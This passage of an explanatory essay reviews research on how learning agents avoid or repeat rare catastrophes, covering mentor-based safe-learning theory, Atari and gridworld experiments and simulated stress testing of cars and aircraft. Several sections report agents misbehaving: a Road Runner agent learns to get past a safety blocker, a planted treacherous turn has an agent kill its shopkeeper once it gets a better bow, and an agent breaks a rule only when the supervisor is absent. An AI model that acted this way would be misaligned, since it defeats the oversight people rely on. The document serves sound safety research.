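Advice from a similar situation is almost as safe as advice for the current one, and L limits how quickly safety declines as the situations become less similar.

That assumption alone is not enough. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks for help on a vanishing fraction of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from advice in another.

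For example, with a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the agent has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, even if every question falls in a different one. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only one in 40,000, so no single mistake would look alarming to an observer. But there are about 450,000 wrong guesses, and the chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

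The positive result therefore assumes that the agent knows a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. One measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension. For a choice between two actions, this is the largest number of situations in which the class can produce every possible combination of actions. Rules of the form "delete any folder older than a certain age" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule deletes the newer of two folders and keeps the older. The theorem requires a finite VC dimension and situations that are not too concentrated on a few cases. It also holds when an adversary chooses the situations, if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity.

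The algorithm runs an ordinary learner that predicts the mentor's action. Before acting on a prediction, the agent checks whether the mentor took that action when asked for help in a sufficiently similar past situation. If not, it asks for help. The learner keeps mistakes infrequent, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. If n numbers describe each situation, the added risk of catastrophe shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

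In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) add the goal of earning reward in an environment that the agent can change permanently, because an agent that does nothing useful can easily avoid catastrophe. They keep the assumptions about similarity and the mentor's policy, and apply the similarity assumption to how actions change the environment. They prove that an agent whose added risk goes to zero for every possible pattern of danger also reaches nearly the same situations as the mentor, and so earns nearly the same reward. Missing a permanent opportunity counts against the agent just as falling into a trap does. Over T steps, both the total shortfall in reward and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

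The fraction of steps on which the agent asks a question falls to zero, but very slowly. Ignoring constants, an agent that runs for a million steps would ask on about 3% of them if one number described each situation, and on about 53% if ten numbers did. With ten numbers and a trillion steps, it would still ask on 28%. Plaut and colleagues call these bounds "only barely sublinear" when many numbers describe each situation, and suggest that giving the agent data before it starts could improve them considerably. These theorems do not cover agents built on language models, which start with a great deal of such data.

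The agent also needs a perfect measure of similarity. Suppose it has learned that it can safely delete data from a server that has a working backup. If its description of a server leaves out backups, it will treat an otherwise identical server without one as familiar and delete the only copy of the data without asking. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem.

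They also point out that their model leaves out learning from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe, such as a serious case of food poisoning that makes someone more careful about what they eat. The guarantee therefore doesn't rely on near misses. The proofs apply to algorithms with an explicit rule for when to ask a mentor, not to every system that has access to a mentor. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee that an agent will follow such a rule.

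The table compares the methods against the four conditions. In methods where the agent asks for help, the mentor's advice replaces a correction, and the agent does not have to try the dangerous action first.

| Method | Must the learner experience the catastrophe? | Who supplies the missing knowledge? | Which of the four conditions does it assume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's exhaustive search | Yes, in imaginary episodes | The oracle | The attempt is recognised |
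| Christiano's adversary game | Yes, in imaginary episodes | The oracle and the adversary | The situation arises; the attempt is recognised |
| Bandit version | Yes, in simulation or on paper | Whoever guesses where catastrophes lie, and whoever labels them | The situation arises; the attempt is recognised; the correction holds in reality |
| Asymptotically optimal agent (Cohen and colleagues) | Yes, in reality, unless it becomes inaccessible | Nobody | None, and no correction is permanent |
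| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | No | The mentor | The correction holds, because the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy |
| Delegative reinforcement learning (Kosoy) | No | An advisor who never enters traps | The correction holds, because one of a finite list of hypotheses is true |
| Asking in unfamiliar situations (Plaut and colleagues) | No | The mentor, plus a perfect measure of similarity | The correction holds, because advice carries over to similar situations |

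## Experiments with agents in games and control tasks

Researchers have also trained small, ordinary learning agents in video games and simulated control tasks, chosen one outcome to count as a catastrophe, and recorded how often it happened. Most of this work dates from 2016 to 2022, and the agents started with little or no knowledge of their task. These experiments were a favourable test of the optimistic claim because the dangerous situation usually came up often, the agents got into it by accident, and a program or a person could easily recognise the failure. But the agents often repeated the failure after being corrected.

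### Forgetting a danger

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes a game called Adventure Seeker that should be easy to master. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn, it moves left or right by 0.01, plus random noise, and earns a reward equal to its position. If it goes past either end, it falls off, which ends the episode and counts as a catastrophe. A sensible player would walk up the hill and step back whenever it got close to the edge.

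Lipton and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The DQN soon learned to avoid falling. As training went on, however, it switched to moving right wherever it was, and fell again. The cause is a known weakness of neural networks called catastrophic forgetting, which works like this:

1. Early in training the agent falls often, so its store of recent experience contains many falls. Training on them lowers the estimated value of moving right near the edge.
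2. The agent stops falling, and safe experience gradually replaces the falls in the store.
3. The network now trains almost entirely on positions far from the edge, where moving right pays. The same network also produces the estimates for positions near the edge, so these change too, and no recent experience corrects them.
4. The estimate for moving right near the edge rises until the agent prefers it. The agent falls, and the cycle starts again.

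A larger store only delays the problem. If an agent falls 1,000 times in its first 100,000 steps, falls make up 1% of its experience, but after another 100 million safe steps they make up about 0.001%. An agent that keeps a separate table entry for each situation doesn't forget this way, because changing one entry doesn't change the others. The disk-space agent in the earlier arithmetic lost its caution by deleting harmless folders, but a neural network could lose the same caution without deleting anything.

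Saunders and colleagues tested this explanation in Pong. They defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle entering a zone at the bottom of the screen, and set a penalty larger than anything the agent could win in a game. The agent learned to stay out most of the time, but its rate of entry settled at a low level above zero. They then counted how often an agent that had learned the game with a safeguard blocking its dangerous moves still attempted one. Some of these attempts might have come from the randomness in the agent's choices, so they switched off the randomness and the learning separately.

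| Attempts to enter the zone per 1,000 episodes | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses partly at random | 12 | 3 |
| Agent always takes its top-rated action | 79 | 0 |

Switching off learning helped, but removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not, which suggests that the agent's failures came from forgetting. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%. Testers who sampled the policy when that probability was low would have badly misjudged what it would do a little later. Freezing the policy solves this particular problem if the developers freeze a good version and don't need to train it again.

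Lipton and colleagues wanted agents that could go on learning, so they added a second network, the fear model. Whenever the agent suffers a catastrophe, the last few steps before it go into a permanent store of dangerous situations, and the earlier steps go into a store of safe ones. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both stores, however rare catastrophes have become, and estimates the probability F(s′) that a catastrophe is only a few steps away from situation s′. The DQN normally moves its estimate for an action towards the reward r plus the value of the best next action. With the fear model, the target becomes

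r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of action a′ in the next situation and λ sets the size of the penalty.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, was harder. An ordinary DQN eventually failed at a constant rate. A fear model trained to predict failures five steps ahead helped on some runs, but on others it predicted the fall only once it was unavoidable. Lipton and colleagues therefore trained it to predict failures 20 steps ahead.

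The researchers also tested the fear model on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent with the fear model scored more points and died less often. In Seaquest, it scored more points but died about as often, perhaps because it had found a way to gain points by sacrificing lives. The fear model penalizes danger, but an agent will still accept the penalty if the reward is high enough. The model also learns only from catastrophes that have already happened.

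Lipton and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, training the agent on catastrophic situations more often, but found no improvement over the ordinary DQN. Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, met a similar problem with a simulated car that earned one point for reaching a target and lost one for hitting a boundary or another moving vehicle. The car still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps, and they suspected it was forgetting what it had learned. They saved the starting position of every episode that ended badly and began some later episodes from those positions.

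This replay clearly changed the agent's estimates of which positions were valuable, and the car drove more cautiously. Its average reward did not improve, but replay could still have reduced crashes. A car that avoids one crash but also misses one target ends up with the same score.

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a later experiment that prevented an agent from repeating catastrophic mistakes. The agent moved through a grid, earning 10 points for reaching a goal and losing 1,000 for stepping into lava. About 94% of episodes contained no lava. The agent could not see the lava, but it received a code that identified the arrangement it faced, with the rarest arrangements sharing one code. After each catastrophe, a table recorded the situation and the action, and the agent could no longer choose that action in that situation.

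This agent never repeated a mistake. An ordinary agent and agents using three established safety methods all repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes, and several ended up hardly moving. When ten agents shared one table, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than when each kept its own. Fleets of cars or copies of an AI system could share records of their mistakes in the same way.

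However, each entry in the table requires one catastrophe, and the grid allowed about 2 × 10²⁵ arrangements of lava. Shperberg and colleagues deliberately made it impossible to learn about one arrangement from another, and they assumed that the agent would be told at once which action had been the mistake. A table of this kind also helps only when exactly the same situation recurs. It can permanently correct a mistake, but only one that people can tolerate happening once.

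### Blocking the action before it happens

Saunders and colleagues wanted to train agents without a single catastrophe. A person watched an untrained agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent received a penalty each time it attempted such an action. A neural network, called the blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and replaced the person for the rest of training, which ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

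The catastrophes were entering the forbidden zone in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. All three could be avoided at the last moment, so the overseer did not have to be good at the game. When nobody blocked their actions, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Players have no reason to avoid the zone in Pong. They do have reason to avoid the catastrophes in the other two games, but the agents never became skilled enough to do so.

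In Pong and Space Invaders, the blocker prevented every catastrophe and the agents still played well. The Pong blocker also stopped agents with different designs, including one that Saunders and colleagues had previously rewarded for entering the zone. This is encouraging because the safeguard did not depend on the agent having learned to avoid the zone.

The blocker worked less well in Road Runner. Agents in that game tend to discover that dying at a certain moment sends them back to repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the agent found another way, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with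 no oversight. The blocker presumably failed because this position looked unlike its training examples.

The agent learned to get past the blocker, though nobody had designed it to, because it tried actions partly at random and training reinforced whatever got through and earned points. The low number of deaths early in training therefore gave little assurance about later training. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled examples and retrained the blocker, which cut deaths from 2,000 per million frames to 100. The rate without oversight was 5,000, so the final blocker prevented about 98% of the deaths.

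The method also takes a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time per observation × observations per catastrophic one × catastrophic examples needed

In Pong, the overseer spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples, which comes to a little over four hours of oversight. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone at the bottom of the screen, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days, even though the rule for avoiding catastrophe is simple. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch them.

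A skilled agent is thus a poor source of examples, because it seldom gets into trouble. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore aggressively at first and so meet many catastrophes. An ordinary training run already produces roughly this kind of agent in its earlier, less skilled versions.

### Using old failures to find new ones

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used earlier versions of each agent to search for the failures that remained after training. In one simulator, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks, and any collision with a wall counted as a catastrophe. In the other, an agent controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose, and falling over counted as a catastrophe. By the end of training, in the median case, the car crashed about once in 1,000 episodes and the humanoid fell about once in 110,000.

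A network that predicts failure would normally need many examples of the final agent failing, and there were too few. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained it on earlier versions:

1. They recorded the starting conditions of each training episode, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed. Where the agent's actions included random noise, they recorded the amount. They left out the very beginning of training, when the agent failed most of the time.
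2. They trained a network to predict the chance of failure from this information.
3. To test the final agent, they drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses from the simulator's normal range, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with fresh draws until it failed.

The method works if the final agent has trouble in roughly the same places as its predecessors. Suppose an early driver crashes 100 times as often as the final one, but mostly on the same sharp bends. It provides 100 times as many examples of dangerous bends. The network may greatly overestimate how often the final driver will crash, but the search only needs it to rank the tracks correctly.

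| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Average episodes to find a failure by random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Average episodes with the guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Speed-up | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate by random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate it with the guided method | 750 | 15,000 |

The first three rows give medians for five agents. The estimates in the last two rows fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

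The humanoid agents trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes, more than were used in training, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. Developers usually test for much less time than they train, so they would probably have concluded that the agent did not fall. Random testing took an average of 77 hours to find a failure. The guided search took six minutes, after 70 minutes of training the predictor.

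Uesato and colleagues estimated the failure rates with importance sampling. The theorem behind *Online Learning 2* requires a guess about which situations are dangerous, and Uesato and colleagues based theirs on the training history. Their work is the most direct evidence from small agents that failures during training can help people find the rare failures that remain afterward.

Repeating the old failures was less reliable. For the humanoid, rerunning the starting poses that had led to falls in training took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, but one of the five agents didn't fall from any of those poses. It had learned to handle them but could still fall from others, so a developer who tested only the old failures would have passed it.

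Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training and found that the failure rate rose as well as fell, so the last version was not necessarily the safest. They attribute this to the rarity of failures late in training, which left the learning process with little to correct. Random testing could not separate the good versions from the bad, because 36 of the 50 never failed during the tests. With the guided method, they picked a version that was more than three times as reliable. They had also trained the driving agent on sharper bends than the test tracks contained, which cut its failure rate roughly 20-fold.

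The method depends on early failures resembling later ones, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it would not suffice otherwise. Crashes and falls are failures of skill, so they happen in places that are difficult for both weak and strong agents. An early disk-space agent that deletes folders at random would likewise show which servers hold irreplaceable records. The designers would learn much less from it about a later agent that has learned to look for an administrator's password, because the early agent never got far enough to try that.

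### Trying to produce a treacherous turn

A treacherous turn would also be hard to predict from an agent's early failures. Armstrong (2016) proposed a small game to illustrate this in *A toy model of the treacherous turn*. An agent collects crystals for a shopkeeper, who rewards it with hearts from a machine. If the agent could get rid of the shopkeeper, it could operate the machine itself and take any number of hearts. Trazzi (2018) implemented the game in *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn*.

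*Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules of Trazzi's game. The game takes place on a grid of 24 squares and lasts 200 steps. The agent has a bow from the start, but for the first 100 steps each shot at the shopkeeper has a 50% chance of killing him, and a miss carries a penalty equal to 10 hearts. Using the machine while he is alive carries a penalty of 100. After step 100 the agent gets a bow that never misses.

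Trazzi trained an agent that kept its value estimates in a table. It learned to collect crystals for the first 100 steps and then to kill the shopkeeper and take the hearts. This looks exactly like a treacherous turn within a single episode, but not over the whole of training, because the agent had to kill the shopkeeper in earlier episodes to learn that doing so increased its reward. As Shah's claim implies, anyone watching would have had plenty of warning. The agent had also only memorised a sequence of moves, and it failed completely if it started from a different square.

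Ashcraft and colleagues tried to get the same behaviour from a neural network that could cope with changes in the layout. They randomised the positions of the agent and several objects, and adjusted the rewards so that killing the shopkeeper earned more reward than honest work once the agent had the better bow. The turn did not emerge. The agent struggled to learn to deliver crystals, and once it had, it stopped exploring and never discovered the more rewarding alternative.

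The researchers then deliberately trained this behaviour into an agent, using a method for planting hidden "trojan" behaviour in a network. Four copies of the game never gave the agent the better bow and rewarded it only for delivering crystals. Four others gave it the bow immediately and rewarded it only for killing the shopkeeper and taking hearts. The resulting agent never shot the shopkeeper in 100 test episodes without the better bow, and shot him in all 100 episodes with it.

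In a third test, the better bow arrived partway through the episode, which had never happened in training. The agent did not shoot before the bow arrived, and it shot the shopkeeper afterwards in 88 of 100 episodes. A second agent, trained only from positions where killing earned more reward than working, did so in 75. The switch from good to bad behaviour within an episode emerged without direct training, although Ashcraft and colleagues had built in both behaviours. Testers who never supplied the better bow would have seen no bad behaviour, however many episodes they ran.

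Ashcraft and colleagues also used a simpler game from Google DeepMind, in which the short route to a goal crosses a square that a supervisor punishes the agent for entering. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. When the supervisor was present in a random half of the training episodes, the agent learned to take the long route under supervision and the short one otherwise, with 100% accuracy. Ashcraft and colleagues class this as planted behaviour too, because the unsupervised episodes rewarded the agent for breaking the rule. But ordinary training with a supervisor who was sometimes absent produced both behaviours, so they did not have to train each one in a separate copy of the game. A review of the unsupervised episodes would have immediately revealed the rule-breaking.

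The failure to produce a natural treacherous turn is mildly reassuring about agents that have to find a takeover by chance, since this one did not find it even when its designers had made it rewarding. But the likely reasons are quite specific to the set-up. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that the important events were too rare, that the rewards varied too widely for the network to learn from them well, and that a small penalty on every step may have obscured other information. They expect that other conditions might still produce a true treacherous turn.

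The result also doesn't show what an agent would do if it didn't have to discover its options by trial and error. An agent that never kills the shopkeeper because it hasn't discovered that option looks the same in training as one that understands the option and is waiting for a better bow. To tell them apart, an experiment would need an agent that could work out the value of killing the shopkeeper from the rules, before firing a shot.

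## Simulated accidents in driving and aviation

Engineers who test cars and aircraft have the longest record of using fast simulation to produce accidents too rare to wait for. They face the same problem as Uesato and colleagues with their simulated drivers, but people's lives depend on the systems these engineers test.

### How far a car would have to drive

American drivers cover nearly three trillion miles a year, and in 2013 there were about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show with 95% confidence how their death rate compared with that of human drivers.

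| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles, for comparison | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| The cars' rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
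| The cars' rate is lower, if it is really 20% below the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles is an instance of the rule of three. Driving that far would take 100 cars about 12 years, running day and night at 25 miles per hour. Driving 11 billion miles would take them more than 500 years, and the test would still have a one-in-five chance of missing the difference. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the test would need 215 billion miles.

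Estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 events, because (1.96/0.2)² is about 96. This number is the same however rare the events are, so safer cars have to drive further to produce them. When the events are deaths, nobody should want to run such a test before releasing the cars, even if driving that many miles were feasible.

Real mileage has grown a great deal since 2016. According to Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo claims more than 200 million miles of driving. That would be enough for every figure in the injury and crash columns if the software had stayed the same throughout, but it is still too little for deaths. At the human rate, 200 million miles would include about two deaths, so even a record of no deaths would not show that the cars were safer than human drivers.

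Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods, including simulation. They warned that some uncertainty would probably remain until the public used the cars, and recommended pilot studies and regulations that could change as evidence came in.

### Importance sampling

Most miles are uneventful, so testers can save time by using importance sampling to simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road. Each crash then counts with a weight, which is the true probability of the situation divided by its probability in the simulator:

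estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that end in failure

Here n is the total number of runs, xᵢ is the situation in run i, P is its probability in reality, and q is its probability in the simulator.

Suppose that on one trip in a million a lorry sheds its load just ahead of the car, and the car crashes each time. The simulator makes the lorry shed its load in one run out of ten, so each crash has a weight of 10⁻⁶/10⁻¹, or 10⁻⁵. In 1,000 runs there are about 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁵/1,000, which gives the correct rate of 10⁻⁶. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million runs to produce as many crashes.

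As in *Online Learning 2*, the method fails if the simulator leaves out a dangerous situation. Suppose the car also crashes whenever floodwater hides the road, which happens on one trip in 100,000, but the simulator doesn't include floods. The true crash rate is then 11 times the estimate. The simulator's builders couldn't detect this error from the results, and extra runs would only make them more confident in the wrong estimate.

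Including floods at their natural frequency would hardly help. A test of 1,000 runs would have a 99% chance of containing no floods. If a flood occurred, it would have a weight of about 1 and raise the estimate to about one in 1,000, which is roughly 90 times too high.

Calculating the weights also requires knowing how common each situation is in real driving. For ordinary traffic, the builders can measure this from recordings.

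### Training the traffic to cause crashes

Other drivers make thousands of decisions during a single trip, and nobody can list every dangerous combination. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, found that adding a few hostile manoeuvres to otherwise normal traffic could greatly reduce the mileage needed without biasing the result. Their method relied on hand-written rules. Much of the same team (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) later trained a neural network to control the traffic around the car and learn when the manoeuvres should happen. They published this method in *Nature* as *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*.

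In the simulator, the other vehicles normally behave like drivers in recorded traffic. At each moment, a separate calculation identifies the vehicle that poses the greatest danger and a hostile manoeuvre for it, such as cutting in. The network learns how likely that vehicle should be to make the manoeuvre. During training, each crash brings a penalty that increases with its importance-sampling weight, which is the crash's real probability divided by its probability in the simulator. The network therefore learns to produce the more realistic crashes often, which makes the final estimate more precise.

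Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because so few moments affect whether a crash happens. The simulator updates ten times a second, and at each step the researchers calculated a cautious estimate of the chance of a crash within the next second or so. They kept only the critical steps and joined them together, so that the outcome of an episode affected only the decisions made at those steps.

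In a preliminary experiment, networks were trained only to make the car crash. A network that trained on all the steps made no progress, while one that trained only on the critical steps, with the other 99.3% removed, learned to cause crashes. In one crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes from behind and caused a collision. The 28 steps in between were not critical and had been removed, so training linked the two manoeuvres directly.

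Feng and colleagues then measured how many tests they needed to estimate a car's crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Tests in normal simulated traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
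| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

In the last two rows, a real car drove around a test track and responded to virtual vehicles that the simulator fed to the car's software.

On the two-lane highway, the car crashed in about one test in 6.3 million in normal traffic and one in 310 in trained traffic. After weighting, the two sets of tests agreed in crash rate, mix of crash types, crash severity and pattern of near misses. But the 234 million tests in normal traffic produced only about 37 crashes, so few that the comparison could easily have missed an error of a quarter or so in the overall rate, and larger errors for the rarer types of crash.

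In an earlier version of the design, Feng and colleagues let the network collect its own training data. Crashes became much more frequent during training, which looked like success, but the crash rate estimated from the resulting traffic was too low. They fixed this by collecting the data with a separate rule that stayed the same throughout training.

These results come from comparing one simulation with another. Feng and colleagues argue that their simulated normal traffic represents real roads because they built it from recorded driving, but it includes only moving vehicles and the road layout, not factors such as weather. The simulated car crashed about once in 1.6 million miles, a third of the rate they cite for average American drivers, but this doesn't show it would be safer than those drivers on a wet road.

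The experiment also measured the car's failures without correcting them. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers could use the near misses to train safer cars, but left that for later work.

### Searching for near collisions between aircraft

Airliners carry a system that watches for nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. While the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace the existing system, TCAS, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for situations in which prototypes of ACAS X failed. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

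Adaptive stress testing sets a learner against the system. In this case the learner influenced what the pilots did when ACAS X was not giving them instructions, by choosing the numbers that started the simulator's random processes. It had no access to the inner workings of ACAS X. Its reward had three parts:

- a fixed bonus if the aircraft came too close
- a penalty equal to their closest distance if they did not, so that it could tell which attempts had nearly succeeded
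- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of what the pilots had just done

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the third part guides the learner towards the most likely route to a failure. Without it, the search could return absurd results, because a pilot can almost always cause a collision by suddenly steering into another aircraft.

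Lee and colleagues ran the search from 100 starting positions with two aircraft and 100 with three. It found near collisions from 18 of the two-aircraft positions and 25 of the three-aircraft positions. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. These figures are not failure rates, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to be dangerous and the search then steered the encounters toward collisions.

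Many of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction. In one encounter, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during those five seconds, so the pilot who then began to climb was climbing towards the other aircraft from below. ACAS X reversed its instruction, but too late.

The search also found a fault in how three aircraft coordinate. In ACAS X, pairs of aircraft exchange messages to decide which will climb and which will descend. If one aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two, it stays level and they go around it. In rare cases all three receive conflicting messages, so they all follow the same instruction and converge at the same height. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search finds real faults.

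The researchers then looked for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 routes to a near collision with ACAS X that TCAS would have prevented, and 39 to one with TCAS that ACAS X would have prevented. ACAS X was safer overall, cutting the risk of a near collision by 17% to 54% in large sets of simulated encounters. But it gives its warnings later, to avoid unnecessary ones, and this sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast. A developer who compared only the averages would have missed these new failures.

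This kind of search does not show that a system is safe. When it found no near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the learner had missed one. Their simulator also had perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so it could not reveal failures that depend on a faulty reading or a pilot who ignores an instruction. Sudden manoeuvres into another aircraft's path are even rarer in reality than in the simulator, because real pilots get early alerts about nearby traffic, which the simulator left out.

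### Generating events that nobody has recorded

Simulators that rely on recorded driving have little data on the most dangerous moments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, a paper from July 2026, still describes real critical events as rare and expensive to collect. Developers have started to fill this gap with world models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of data to generate a changing environment.

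Waymo (2026) describes a simulation model that it adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo's model produces the camera images and laser distance readings that a car would receive, and the company says it can simulate events such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. TTNews, a transport news outlet, quotes a Waymo spokeswoman as saying that the model lets the company explore situations its fleet had never directly observed.

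A world model could help with the worst weakness of importance sampling, because it lets the simulator produce situations that no recording contains. If the car drives into simulated floodwater, the developer has found a fault to work on. Estimating the risk is harder, because the weight for a flood depends on how often floods really occur, which a world model does not supply. Simulated tyres may also grip snow differently from real ones, even when the snowy road looks realistic.

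The most direct check would be to compare a fleet's simulated crash rate with its record on the road. A company with 200 million real miles has enough data to do this for injuries and minor crashes. It could not check predictions about deaths nearly as well, or check predictions about events its cars have never encountered at all.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the street. Cruise commissioned reports from a law firm and from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the accident from them:

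1. The woman crossed against the signal and stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way.
2. A human driver in that lane hit her at about 22 miles per hour, and the impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car.
3. The Cruise car started braking just before it hit her, at nearly 19 miles per hour. It ran over her and came to a stop, leaving her underneath.
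4. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again to pull over, a manoeuvre that its designers had intended as a safety measure.
5. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped because it detected a slipping wheel, and it never recognised that someone was underneath. It could otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

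She survived with serious injuries. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the car had behaved as designed in a situation its designers had not prepared it for. Some Cruise staff dismissed the idea that the car could have kept track of her through the first impact as "unrealistic" or an "insane hypothetical". They said this after the accident, so it doesn't prove that Cruise had never simulated anything like it. But engineers who think a situation is too far-fetched are unlikely to put it in a simulator.

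Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, but Koopman is more critical. Nearly five seconds before the car hit the woman, it predicted that her path and the other vehicle's could meet, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. It could still have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane.

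A search for collisions might have found the first impact, but it could easily have missed the dragging. Lee and colleagues' simulator, for example, ends a run as soon as a failure occurs. A driving simulator that did the same would stop when the car hit the woman, before the car began to pull over. To find the dragging, the simulator's builders would have had to keep the simulation running and model a person trapped under the car, where the car's body blocked some of its sensors.

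People were also slow to recognise how serious the accident was. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds and saw that it had hit someone, yet Cruise classed the collision as minor for about two hours. No internal message stated clearly that the car had dragged her until 3:45 the next morning. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company later recalled 950 vehicles. The accident was catastrophic but not decisive, since people could still take the cars off the road and change them.

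### What general-purpose AI may lack

Simulation works well for cars and aircraft partly because engineers understand how they move. They can closely predict where an aircraft will be in a second from its present position, speed and direction. Some of what a general-purpose AI system does is even easier to simulate, since deleting a file has the same effect on a simulated server as on a real one. But engineers have no comparable way to predict how administrators would react to the disk-space agent's explanation for the missing file, and an agent's most harmful plans may depend on such reactions.

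A program can also recognise a near mid-air collision from two distances, and the search can use the same distances to measure how close a simulation came to one. It is much harder to measure how close an AI agent has come to taking control of an organisation's computers. An agent that asks for wider permissions may be moving towards that or just doing its job. How often an agent will meet different situations is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues based the simulated pilots' ordinary behaviour on a large body of US radar data, but developers of a new AI agent have no such record.

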